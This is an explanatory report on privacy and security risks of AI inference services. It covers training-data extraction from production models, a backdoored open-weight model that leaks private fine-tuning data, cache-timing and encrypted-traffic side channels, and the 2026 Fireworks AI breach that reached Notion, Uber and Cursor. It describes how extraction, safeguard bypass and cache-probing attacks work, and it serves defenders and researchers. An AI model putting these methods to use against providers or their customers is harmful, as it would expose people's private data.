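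Extraction attacks go further and recover the training text itself. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes an unusual kind of prompt that made ChatGPT stop responding as an assistant and produce raw text. The researchers compared this output with a large collection of web pages to identify copied passages. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct pieces of training data, some of which contained people's contact details. With this prompt, the model repeated training data about 150 times as often as in normal use. OpenAI has long since replaced that model, but the experiment showed that a model can have memorised much more than appears in ordinary chats.

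Newer production models also memorise long texts. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked four models to continue well-known books from their openings. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, but only 4% from GPT-4.1. They first had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1.

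These rates don't apply to a company's private documents. Copies and quotations of a famous novel appear all over the web, while a private contract may appear in the training data once, if at all. An attacker would also need to know how the contract begins, or recognise it in the output. The main providers also promise not to train on business data, which lowers the risk further.

Fine-tuning is a more realistic concern for a business, because the training set is small, often private, and usually passes through the model several times. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack in which someone publishes an open-weight model with a hidden backdoor and waits for another company to fine-tune it. By querying the fine-tuned model, the attacker perfectly recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 private questions from the fine-tuning data, and up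 to 94.9% in more favourable conditions. The attacker never sees the company's files, so protecting them doesn't prevent the attack. The attack depends on a malicious model maker, and the results don't show how often a clean base model would leak such data.

### What European law requires

If the data concerns identifiable people, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) assigns duties to each organisation in the chain. The controller, such as the employer in the Notion example, decides why and how to use the data. A processor, such as Notion, handles the data on the controller's behalf, and a sub-processor handles it on a processor's behalf.

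Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract that binds the processor to follow the controller's documented instructions, keep the data secure, allow audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends. A processor that breaks these rules by using the data for its own purposes, such as training its own models, becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis.

The processor also needs the controller's written permission to bring in a sub-processor. If the permission is general, the processor must announce each change so that the controller can object, as Notion's customers can. The processor must impose the same data-protection duties on the sub-processor and remains fully liable to the controller if the sub-processor fails. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in *Opinion 22/2024* that controllers should have the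 identity of every sub-processor readily available, however long the chain. A company that uses an undisclosed chain of resellers can't identify every sub-processor.

A company also has legal duties over where its data goes, because the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area. OpenAI lets approved customers choose the region where it stores their data, but it offers local processing in only some of those regions. Europe has both, while regions such as Britain, Canada and Japan have only storage, so OpenAI may process the text and temporarily store it elsewhere. Account details and usage statistics can leave the chosen region in either case.

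After a breach of personal data, a processor must tell the controller "without undue delay". The controller has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring notice to the regulator only when the risk is high.

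The 72-hour limit doesn't cover delays earlier in the chain. Suppose a model host takes five days to tell an app company about a breach, and the app company takes three more to tell its customer. The customer's 72 hours generally start only then, so the regulator could hear of the breach 11 days after the host discovered it, even if the customer meets its deadline. A customer can shorten the wait by putting a fixed limit, such as 24 hours, in its contract with the app company. But it has no contract with the host, so it has to rely on the app company to demand a similar limit from the host.

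## Can other customers or eavesdroppers learn what was sent?

Other customers and eavesdroppers can sometimes learn something about what was sent without breaking into any system. Another customer of the same service may be able to check whether somebody recently sent a particular text, and a person watching the network may be able to recognise the topic of an encrypted chat. Both attacks use side channels, mainly response times and message sizes. Reading another customer's text in full usually requires a flaw in the isolation between customers.

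### Why tenants share machines

A provider loads a model once and runs many customers' requests through it together, because giving every customer a separate machine would leave many of those machines idle for much of the day. As Sun and Xiao (2026) explain in *Where the Savings Go*, the serving program works in short steps. In each step, it takes waiting requests, usually in order of arrival, until it reaches a limit such as 2,048 tokens, and processes them as one batch.

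Providers save more work with prompt caching:

1. As the model reads a prompt, it computes a set of numbers for each token, called keys and values, which it needs again for every later token.
2. The service keeps these numbers after it has answered, for between about five minutes and 24 hours.
3. When a new request arrives, the service compares its opening with the stored ones, block by block. The serving program vLLM uses blocks of 16 tokens.
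4. The service reuses the stored numbers up to the first block that differs, and computes the rest.

Only a matching opening helps, because the numbers for each token depend on all the tokens before it, as *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) explains. A different first word spoils the whole match, while a different last word costs almost nothing. To find matches quickly, the service gives each block a key:

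key of block j = H(key of block j − 1, tokens in block j)

H is a hash function, which turns data into a short fingerprint. The formula does not include the customer's identity, so two customers whose requests begin with the same text get the same keys and share the stored numbers. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) describes systems that extend this reuse by storing the numbers where any of a provider's servers can fetch them.

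In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) found that a small open-weight model took 149.6 milliseconds to produce the first token of its answer when a 2,119-token prompt opening was new, and 32.8 milliseconds, or 78% less, when the opening was cached. Providers pass some of the saving on to customers through lower prices. OpenAI, for instance, charged 90% less for cached input tokens on its GPT-5 models.

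### How a fast answer gives somebody away

On the server Addagada measured, an attacker who sent a long opening for the first time and got an answer in 33 milliseconds instead of 150 could conclude that someone else had recently sent the same opening.

Over the internet, varying delays make the difference harder to see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that answers take 400 milliseconds on average for a new opening and 350 for a cached one. If individual times typically vary by 100 milliseconds either way, a single answer that takes 370 milliseconds could come from either. But the average of 100 answers typically varies by only 100/√100 = 10 milliseconds, so averages of about 400 and 350 are easy to tell apart.

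Researchers can repeat the measurement with fresh text each time because they control both accounts. An attacker checking one particular text can't just send it 100 times, because the first attempt puts the text in the cache and makes the later answers fast.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, used repeated timing to audit 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and a second account sent a prompt that began with the same 95%. The researchers collected 250 response times this way and 250 for entirely new prompts, then compared them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two sets of times:

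D = largest value, over all times t, of (share of repeated openings answered within t − share of new openings answered within t)

If 80% of the repeated openings but 20% of the new ones get an answer within 350 milliseconds, the gap at that point is 0.6. Without caching, the two shares should rise together and D should stay close to zero. Gu and colleagues counted a result as caching only if the chance of a gap that large without caching was less than one in 100 million.

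Tests detected caching at eight providers. Seven of these shared a cache between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks AI, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache belonged to an embedding model. OpenAI's chat model shared its cache only within an organisation, as the company's documentation said. Anthropic's chat model also shared its cache only within an organisation.

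Gu and colleagues told the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. The results for the other nine providers don't prove that they had no caches. DeepSeek said publicly that it cached prompts, yet its response times showed no difference. Together AI was also one of the nine, and its co-founder Percy Liang, who helped develop the model-identity test, co-wrote this study.

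### How gateways reopened the leak

Providers that separate caches usually do so by account or organisation. If a gateway sends all its customers' requests through its own account, the provider treats them as coming from one customer and lets them share a cache.

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested this at OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks AI in November and December 2025. Two accounts that used the providers directly could not detect each other's prompts. When two accounts went through OpenRouter with its default settings, all three providers showed some cache sharing. Response times revealed it at Fireworks, while Groq and OpenAI report in their responses how many input tokens came from the cache. Of the second account's requests that should have produced a cache match, Groq reported a match for all of them and OpenAI for 4.8%. The sharing disappeared when each customer supplied their own provider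 key. Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter in November 2025. The company acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not respond to the invitation he sent.

In summer 2026, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, found the same problem on a larger scale. Their test takes four requests. With two customers of a gateway that shared one OpenAI account, it gave these results:

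| Request | Tokens from the cache | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| First customer sends a long random text | 0 | The text is new |
| Second customer sends the same text | 1,408 | The second customer can detect the first one's text |
| First customer sends it again | 1,408 | The cache still holds the text |
| Second customer sends a different text | 0 | The service doesn't report a match for everything |

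The researchers ran five open-source gateways, and all five gave this result with OpenAI and a similar one with Anthropic. None separated customers' provider accounts by default. On OpenRouter, the researchers looked at 28 closed models that ranked among the most used in one week. Twelve leaked on at least one route, one did not leak on the route tested, and the other 15 gave no clear result or went untested.

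A gateway can't easily give every customer a separate provider account. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and doesn't let customers buy extra organisations through its website. Anthropic separates caches by workspace but allows only 100 workspaces per organisation. A gateway with thousands of customers therefore has to let some of them share a cache unless the provider offers another way to separate them.

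The test shows only that some customer behind the gateway recently sent a text that the attacker already has. A company could still run it to confirm that a rival uses a leaked set of instructions, or that somebody is working on a particular confidential document. It is easier to guess which customer sent the text when the gateway has fewer customers.

### From checking a text to reading one

Attackers guess an unknown text piece by piece. They start from a known opening, try several possible next tokens, keep the one that matches the cache, and repeat. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* and *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that this could work on open-source serving programs.

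The laboratory results depended on favourable conditions. According to Gu and colleagues, the 2024 experiment had no network delays, used knowledge of what prompts were likely to contain, and cleared the cache between measurements, yet still needed more than 200 measurements per token on average. They could not build a practical version for live services. One wrong token ruins all the later guesses, and each guess adds the attacker's own text to the cache.

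Block sizes make guessing harder still. With blocks of 16 tokens and a vocabulary of 152,000, an attacker who knows nothing about the next block would have to search

152,000¹⁶ ≈ 10⁸³ possibilities

Addagada points out that messages that follow a fixed form are much easier to guess. If an app always sends "Show transactions for account" followed by an eight-digit number, there are at most 100 million possibilities, and an attacker can check one particular account with a single request. Large blocks therefore protect a private letter much better than a customer number.

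Sun and colleagues later recovered a hidden text through a live gateway, under tightly controlled conditions. One of their accounts, acting as the victim, sent a known passage followed by eight secret words, each chosen from the same four options. Another account, which didn't know the choices, identified all eight. The service reported one more cached token for a right guess than for the wrong ones. The experiment took 258 requests, half of them for a control run without the victim.

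There were only 4⁸ = 65,536 possible answers. With a list of 2,048 words, the same procedure would need 98,370 requests for eight words. Two other live runs with eight choices per word stopped early because a request failed to match even the known opening. Some routes report cached tokens only in blocks of 128, which hides most single-word increases. The experiment showed that an attacker can recover unknown text on a live service, but not that anyone could routinely read other people's letters or contracts.

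Attackers' tools may improve, however. *Mirage* (2026), which proposes a defence, assumes an attacker who opens several accounts, sends carefully timed batches and trains a private model to produce better guesses. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that the strength of the leak depends on the length of the opening, the model's size, the hardware and the server's load, so a success rate from one server doesn't apply to all servers.

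### Hiding the leak, and what separate caches cost

Sun and Xiao found that delaying the fast answers from a shared cache isn't enough to hide a match. When the server skips work for one request, every request waiting behind it finishes earlier, so an attacker can ignore the answer to the test request and time other requests sent just after it. On an idle laboratory server, a match of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner.

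They then replayed recorded traffic from a real service on one laboratory server, at up to half its capacity. They could tell from a single attempt whether a text of at least 256 tokens was in the cache, with an advantage of at least 0.98. The advantage is the chance of a correct "yes" minus the chance of a false "yes", so chances of 99% and 1% would give an advantage of 0.98.

The attack works only if no other customer's request arrives at the wrong moment. On the tested hardware, the attacker had an 80% chance of avoiding such interference only if fewer than about ten other requests arrived per second. If a provider spreads requests over several servers without regard to their caches, each attempt tests only the server it reaches. Random delays can hide the signal, but on an idle server they had to average 9 to 16 times the time the cache saved to reduce the attacker's advantage to 0.1,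 which defeats the purpose of the cache.

The simplest fix is to include a secret value for each customer in the key of the first block. The same text then gets different keys for different customers, so no customer can match another's keys. vLLM already supports this.

The cost of separate caches depends on how much text customers have in common. Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep most of the benefit of caching because two people rarely send the same long opening. That is less true of software agents, which begin every request with thousands of tokens of standard instructions. When Sun and colleagues modelled 5,713 such requests, fully separate caches cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as a shared cache. Sharing only the public instructions and separating everything after them cost 1.7 to 2.5% more than a shared cache.

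That cheaper arrangement requires the provider or gateway to know exactly where the private text begins. SafeKV, a defence that Zhou and colleagues review, uses software to decide which text is sensitive and shares the rest. It processed up to 2.66 times as many requests as a system with a separate cache for each user, and stopped more than 94% of timing attacks on average. A customer whose private text SafeKV wrongly classed as harmless would still be exposed. Sun and Xiao also proved that if a service reveals nothing about other customers' text, no customer can gain any speed from that text, so the provider can keep the saving but can't safely pass it on as faster responses.

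### What encrypted traffic reveals

An eavesdropper doesn't need an account with the provider. An internet company, a government or somebody on the same café Wi-Fi can see when encrypted messages pass and how large they are. Encryption hides the words but almost preserves their length:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

Chat services usually send an answer as the model writes it, often one token per message. Suppose each message is 100 bytes longer than its token (an invented figure) and the answer begins "The capital of France", with each space counted as part of the next word. The eavesdropper then sees messages of 103, 108, 103 and 107 bytes. Many phrases fit the lengths 3, 8, 3 and 7, but far fewer fit a long series. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 study that used such lengths to reconstruct 29% of the answers in traffic from commercial assistants and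 to infer the topic of 55%. The internet company Cloudflare responded by adding random padding to each message.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to recognise only the topic of a question. They asked 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, 100 times each, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They recorded the encrypted answers and trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the messages. This also worked on some services that send several tokens at once.

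The study scores each classifier on how well it finds the target questions without false alarms, rather than on simple accuracy. A perfect score is 100%, and guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models, including several from OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek. Google's models scored 82 to 84%, and Amazon's 71 to 78%.

A classifier with a high score can still raise mostly false alarms, because very few people ask about any one sensitive topic. If one chat in 10,001 is about money laundering, and a classifier catches it but also flags 1% of the other 10,000, then 100 of its 101 alarms are false.

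McDonald and Bar Or projected that, at this ratio, the classifier could find 20% of the target chats for 17 models with no false alarms. But the published figures imply that the classifiers were tested on only about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total. One false alarm among those would mean about four in 10,000, and fewer than 5% of the alarms would then be correct. The test is too small to distinguish a classifier with no false alarms from one with a few, and McDonald and Bar Or advise caution. They also tested only one topic and single questions. Longer chats could reveal more, while the variety of real traffic could make topics harder to recognise.

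They measured three defences, each on a version of GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect:

| Defence | Classifier's score before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add text of random length to each message | 97.5% → 92.9% | Larger messages |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% → 94.8% | The answer appears in jumps |
| Insert dummy messages | 98.1% → 93.3% | Two to three times as much traffic |

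Sending tokens in groups worked much better on most other models. McDonald and Bar Or judged that padding probably made the known attacks impractical despite the seemingly small drop it caused, because even a few more false alarms make a search for rare topics useless.

The researchers began to warn providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft used random padding. Some other providers declined to act, and several had not replied by November. All the scores for the 28 models date from before the fixes.

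### When one tenant's code reaches another's data

A side channel reveals a topic or whether a guess is correct. A tenant whose program escapes its own part of a shared system may be able to read other tenants' prompts, files and passwords directly. Inference hosts face this danger because many let customers upload models, and some model files can run code when a server loads them.

Wiz, the company that later found DeepSeek's open database, demonstrated three such escapes on live platforms in 2024. At Hugging Face, its researchers uploaded a model that ran their code on the company's servers, then gained wider access to the group of machines that also ran other customers' models. At Replicate, they used a malicious model to reach a queue of several customers' requests and results, which they could have read or changed. At SAP AI Core, a service on which businesses train and run models, they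 started with an ordinary customer's permission to run a training job and gained administrator access, which exposed customers' files and cloud passwords. All three companies fixed the flaws after Wiz reported them.

In 2025, Wiz found a similar danger in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which many hosts use. Hosts often separate tenants by running each one's program in a container, a sealed package with its own files and settings. The toolkit lets containers use graphics processors, and a flaw in it allowed a malicious container to take over the whole machine. Nvidia released a fix, but each host that ran its own copy had to install it. A simpler failure of the same kind, described in 2026, let Hugging Face users obtain other users' runtime logs without any malicious code.

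### Has anyone used these leaks?

None of the cache and traffic studies reports a real victim. The live tests used the researchers' own accounts and texts, and Wiz did not report any criminal use of the three flaws it found in 2024.

The lack of known cases of side-channel attacks is weak evidence of safety. An eavesdropper who only records traffic sends nothing that a provider could notice. Cache attacks do send requests, but Sun and Xiao point out that these can look like requests from an honest customer who is sorting long documents and needs a one-word answer for each. A provider that blocked such requests would block that customer too. A company that uses a gateway can at least check its own exposure by opening a second account and running the four-request test on a random text.

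## How did the 2026 breach of Fireworks AI reach its customers?

In October 2026, intruders twice broke into systems used by the inference host Fireworks AI and took data belonging to customers including Notion, Uber and the coding-tool company Cursor. In the thefts these three companies have described, the intruders took stored copies of data, or keys to those copies, rather than requests a model was answering at the time. Cursor's data contained further credentials, which an attacker used to offer Cursor's users a tampered program.

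Fireworks runs open-weight models for other companies and lets them train and test their own versions. In a profile for the research arm of the investment firm Contrary, Bordeaux writes that Fireworks was founded in 2022 and has 304 employees. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the company has more than 10,000 customers and was valued at $17.5 billion in July 2026.

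### The intrusion of 6 October

Fireworks noticed malicious activity on 6 October. It notified affected customers between 7 and 9 October and published a bulletin on the 9th, according to ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*. Somebody had used internal Fireworks credentials to get into customers' accounts. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* attributes the credentials to an employee. Fireworks calls them only "internal", which could also mean a login that its software used.

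According to Cybernews, Fireworks responded to the breach by replacing credentials, removing privileges that accounts didn't need, and making it harder to create new credentials without permission. These repairs suggest that the intruder may have got so far by using a login with more privileges than its normal work required.

At first, Fireworks reported a small loss. The intruder had read environment variables from evaluation jobs, which are programs that test a model on sample questions. Such a program may need an API key to call another model, or a password to fetch its data. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* describes this first account and quotes a later update, in which the company reported much more:

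| Kind of data | First account, October | Later account, November |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets | Environment variables from evaluation jobs in a limited number of accounts | Secrets from a limited set of accounts |
| Account and billing details | No access known | Addresses, invoices, payment history, balances, and the names and descriptions of customers' resources |
| Datasets and models | No evidence of access | Datasets and incomplete models from a limited set of accounts |
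| Live requests and answers | No evidence of access | Not on the list |

Inc. Russia dates the fuller statement to 9 November and adds that the billing data did not include card numbers. "Incomplete" could mean that the intruder copied only parts of the model files, or that customers had not finished training the models. For a month, the public bulletin made the breach look much less serious than it was. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) was still reporting on 7 November that Fireworks had found no evidence of access to models, training data or queries.

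### The intrusion of 24 October

Fireworks kept its research and development machines at an outside cloud company. According to Inc. Russia, that company had a security problem on 23 October. On the 24th, an intruder used that problem to get into Fireworks's development machines and ran an unauthorised program there, which exposed more customer data. This probably explains why TechRadar dates the intrusion to 23 October and ITPro to the 24th.

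Fireworks detected the intruder the same day and closed the route. UNN reports that the intruder had reached tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. The file count is a poor guide to how many people were affected, since one file can hold a single record or a million.

As of 25 October, Fireworks had seen no further successful access to its customer platform. But the exposed files were on development machines outside that platform, and the news reports don't explain why customers' data was there. Even a careful review of the platform's security would not have covered those machines. For a firm that used Notion, the problem began three companies away, at a supplier of Notion's supplier.

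Fireworks informed the police and hired Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It attributes the theft to a financially motivated group that wanted to sell access to language models. In such attacks, called LLMjacking, intruders use stolen credentials to run models at the victim's expense. No known group has claimed the theft, and the reports don't establish whether the same people carried out both intrusions. Fireworks was one of at least 14 AI platforms that reported security incidents between October and early November, according to a count by the security company Wiz, cited by Infobae.

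### Notion: chats copied for usage statistics

Notion sent some questions to open-weight models on Fireworks to answer. It also had Fireworks's models sort chats into categories for Insights, a feature that shows companies how their staff use AI. The stolen chats came from Insights.

UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* gives these dates:

- On the evening of 2 November, Fireworks told its partners about unauthorised access. The first information was that the intruder had reached only synthetic test data, meaning invented records that engineers use to try out software.
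- On the morning of 3 November, Notion disconnected from Fireworks and deleted all its files there.
- On 6 November, Fireworks warned that real customer records might have leaked.
- On 8 November, the companies had a confirmed list of the stolen data.
- On 9 November, Notion began to tell the customers affected.

The theft probably happened on 24 October. A separate UA.News report, based on TechCrunch's coverage, links Notion's loss to the break-in at the cloud company, while ITPro mentions Notion in its account of the earlier intrusion. Fireworks's notice on 2 November fits the later date better, because by 9 October the company had already notified the customers it knew were affected by the earlier intrusion. This isn't conclusive, since Fireworks kept finding losses from that intrusion until November.

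The stolen records contained what people had typed and the model's answers, so they could have exposed any password or API key pasted into a chat. Most of the records did not name the user or identify the workspace, and they left out the results of the assistant's tools. Notion reported that users' saved notes were safe, but its assistant draws on those notes, so an answer in a stolen chat could still have repeated part of one.

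Notion said the breach affected less than 1% of workspaces, while UA.News, summarizing TechCrunch's report, said it affected about 1% of users. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a workspace may belong to a single student or to a company with thousands of employees. The share of users affected could therefore be larger or smaller than the share of workspaces.

### Uber: drivers' licences in shared storage

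Uber had set up a cloud storage environment specifically for its supplier's work. The intruder took images of driver's licences from it, along with the names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers that had been extracted from them as text. The supplier's work therefore appears to have involved reading details from the images.

Sources differ on who was responsible for this storage. Gil, in *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup*, describes it as Uber's account with its supplier. But Uber's lawyers wrote in a filing to Iowa's attorney general, quoted by ITPro, that Uber's own cloud security team oversaw the environment. The filing is the more direct source, and if it is right, Uber ran the storage and Fireworks held credentials that gave access to it.

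Uber had also set up alerts for unauthorised access, but none went off because the intruder used valid credentials and an approved connection. An alert that checks only whether the login is valid can't distinguish a supplier from someone who has stolen its login. The customer would have to notice other signs, such as a login at an unusual time or an unusually large download.

Uber's investigation dated the theft of the licences to 7 October, one day after Fireworks first noticed malicious activity. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection immediately. If both dates are correct, a warning on the 6th might have given Uber time to close the storage before the theft, though Fireworks may not yet have known that Uber was at risk.

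By 13 October, Uber had established that the intruder had accessed drivers' personal information. Fireworks's public bulletin in October reported no evidence of access to personal information, and the company did not publish the wider account until November. The bulletin may have covered only data on Fireworks's own platform, in which case it was accurate but omitted a serious theft that the company's credentials had made possible.

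The public also learned the size of the loss slowly. Whittaker's *Uber confirms hackers stole thousands of drivers’ license information in data breach* listed 2,567 people in Massachusetts, 3,430 in South Carolina and 1,873 in Rhode Island, or 7,870 in total. ITPro later counted at least 16,236 from the states that had published figures. UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers* reported that Uber then told Oregon's attorney general it had notified 149,346 people. That is about 19 times the total for the first three states. The early figures were correct but incomplete, because each state had published only the number of its own residents.

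### Cursor: from one key to a tampered extension

Cursor, which belongs to SpaceX, makes a code editor with built-in AI agents. It used Fireworks to train models as well as to run them. Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) summarises the report that Cursor published on 13 November. The attack went through five steps:

1. Cursor had given Fireworks an access key to a storage bucket, an online folder in which the two companies shared data. Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker obtained it.
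2. The key allowed its holder to read the bucket but not to change anything in it. The attacker copied the contents.
3. The bucket held records of coding agents at work, mostly from 2025. Some of them contained API credentials that nobody had blacked out.
4. With those credentials, the attacker got into several online tools that Cursor used internally.
5. The data from Cursor's internal systems included another credential. On 29 October, the attacker used it to put tampered copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where Cursor's users would download them.

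Credentials easily end up in saved coding-agent sessions. The agent reads a project's files and runs commands, and a developer may paste in a key so that the agent can test a program. If the company saves the whole session, it saves the key too. The credentials in the bucket gave access to Cursor's own tools, so some of the sessions presumably belonged to Cursor's staff.

Cursor reported that the leak of session records affected fewer than 0.05% of its users, and that fewer than 0.01% of its customers had API credentials exposed. These figures describe the direct loss to customers but are a poor measure of how far the attacker could get, because a single working credential to an internal tool would have been enough for the next step.

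The internal tools gave the attacker support records, emails, business contact details, usage figures and archived source code not used in Cursor's product. The tools also held summaries of customers' conversations with coding agents. They held credentials that some customers had sent to Cursor's support staff, so a customer's password could have been exposed even if it had never appeared in a coding session.

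The tampered program was an extension, a small add-on for the code editor. Cursor runs its own marketplace for extensions and delivers them to users from a cache of stored copies. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, explains that the attacker placed the tampered copies in this cache under the real extension's identifier. The copies looked like new versions of the extension users already had, so there was no separate fake product for them to recognise and avoid.

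The tampered versions were available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, or roughly 11 hours. They tried to collect the computer's name, its user's name and its internet address, and to set up lasting remote access for the attacker. Cursor calculated that at most 5,000 users had received them, though not all of those users' computers were necessarily infected.

Cursor told its customers about the tampered extension on 30 October. Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026) covered the announcement but did not mention Fireworks. Cursor explained Fireworks' part in a report two weeks later. The press accounts of that report don't link the exposed key to either intrusion at Fireworks. The 6 October intrusion is a plausible source because it involved stored secrets, but the development machines may also have held keys.

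### Why one theft led to others

Notion and Cursor both lost copies of user data that they had made for a second purpose. When a Notion user asks a question, the model needs the text only until it has answered, but Insights used the chats again so that another model could sort them. Cursor had kept the coding sessions of users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, a setting that excludes their data from training. A promise of zero data retention on ordinary requests wouldn't have removed either copy, because both uses depended on stored records. Users got their answers without the second copy, so they had little reason to think about where it was.

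At Cursor, the copied data then opened other systems. The way the attack spread can be written as a rule, where R₀ is the set of systems that the first stolen key opens, and Rₙ is the set within the attacker's reach after n further rounds:

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ + every system that accepts a credential stored somewhere in Rₙ

R₀ was one bucket, R₁ added Cursor's internal tools, and R₂ added the extension cache. The attack stops spreading when none of the stored credentials opens anything new. A reviewer who looked only at the original key would probably have rated the risk as moderate, since it only gave read access to one folder. The actual risk depended on everything that users and staff had typed into the sessions in that folder.

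Long-lived keys made this possible. If the working credentials came from sessions in 2025, they had remained valid for at least nine months. Any credential that its owner had replaced in that time would have been useless to the attacker. After its monitoring detected unauthorised activity, Cursor deactivated the key it had given Fireworks, but the attacker still had the credentials already copied from the bucket.

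Notion deleted its files at Fireworks ten days after the probable theft, but this did not cancel any API keys in the stolen chats. The keys' owners still had to replace them.

### Who waited for whom

The people who had to replace those keys, or watch for misuse of their identities, learned about the thefts last:

| Customer | Theft or attack | Fireworks told the customer | Customer told the people affected |
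|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | 7 October | 9 October | Notice dated 10 November |
| Notion | Probably 24 October | 2 November, with a more serious warning on 6 November | From 9 November |
| Cursor | 29 October (tampered extension) | Date not reported | 30 October, with the cause on 13 November |

Notion's customers waited about 16 days to be notified. Fireworks took nine of those days to contact Notion, although it had detected the intruder on the first day. It may have needed the time to work out whose files were on the machines. The companies took another six days to confirm a list, and Notion began notifying customers one day later. On 6 November, when it learned that real records might be involved, Notion could have warned everyone who used Insights, even though it did not yet know which chats were missing. That would have alarmed many people whose chats were safe, but the others would have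 been warned three days sooner. The GDPR's 72-hour deadline would not have shortened the wait, because for an employer in Europe it would generally have started only when Notion's notice arrived.

Most of the delay in notifying Uber's drivers came after Fireworks had warned Uber. Fireworks told Uber within two days of the theft, so a faster warning would have made little difference to the drivers. Uber knew four days after the warning that drivers' information was involved, and its notice to Californian drivers is dated 28 days after that. Uber had to identify nearly 150,000 people and prepare notices for many states.

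Cursor could warn its users about the tampered extension without waiting for Fireworks, because the attack had reached a system Cursor ran itself. Cursor knew which versions were malicious and how many users had requested them. Tracing the attack back to the supplier took another two weeks, and customers whose credentials were in the old session records needed that explanation more than the warning about the extension.

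### What limited the damage

Each company had separated some of its systems or data from the part that the intruder reached. Uber's storage for Fireworks gave no access to its other systems. Cursor's main product and official updates ran separately from its internal tools. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that the attack did not affect customers' code repositories or the other extensions in the marketplace. Users who had turned on Privacy Mode had no sessions in the bucket. Notion had sent most of its chats without names or workspace identifiers, which makes them harder to trace to a person unless the text itself identifies the writer.

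The attacker's mistakes also reduced the harm. Rojas reports that errors in the malicious code, and a step that required administrator rights, limited the attempt to set up remote access on most Windows and Mac computers. Without those errors, an outsider could have gained lasting access to the machines of up to 5,000 developers, and through them perhaps to their employers' code. This protection was partly luck, so it is a poor guide to how the next such attack would end.

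Cursor removed the tampered versions, took the marketplace offline, and worked with the hosting company to shut down the attacker's server. Reuters reported that Cursor had rebuilt the marketplace and brought it back online by 30 October. Cursor detected and blocked the last malicious activity on 1 November. It also replaced the exposed credentials and reinstalled its production systems as a precaution. The attacker's remote access can survive after the extension is removed, so removing it is not enough. Security researchers at Sophos advise organisations to find the affected computers, remove the attacker's access from each one and replace every credential those computers could reach.

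Notion has switched off Insights while it investigates and no longer runs open-weight models at Fireworks. Cursor has moved all its model traffic elsewhere and cut Fireworks's access to shared datasets. Both could probably leave quickly because other hosts run open-weight models too. Uber's drivers have fewer options because they can't change a stolen date of birth the way a company can replace an API key. In its November notice, Uber said it had found no misuse of the stolen information and offered the drivers free credit monitoring if they signed up within 90 days.

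## Why are AI platforms attacked for the keys they hold?

An intruder who breaks into a platform that stores API keys for thousands of customers can steal from all of them at once and sell the use of those keys. At the end of October 2026, Wiz published a list of that month's break-ins that included nine such platforms, one of which was Fireworks AI. By 23 November, Wiz had counted about twenty more related incidents.

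### Why platforms keep readable keys

Other platforms besides gateways also hold keys to AI providers. A hosting platform runs its customers' programs, and some of those programs need keys to call models. An evaluation tool sends the same test questions to several models, so a customer who wants to compare three providers gives it three keys.

These platforms also have to be able to read the keys. A website can store just a hash, or fingerprint, of each password and compare fingerprints when somebody logs in. This doesn't work for an API key that a platform uses on a customer's behalf, because the provider expects the key itself. The platform can encrypt the key, but it must keep a way to decrypt it.

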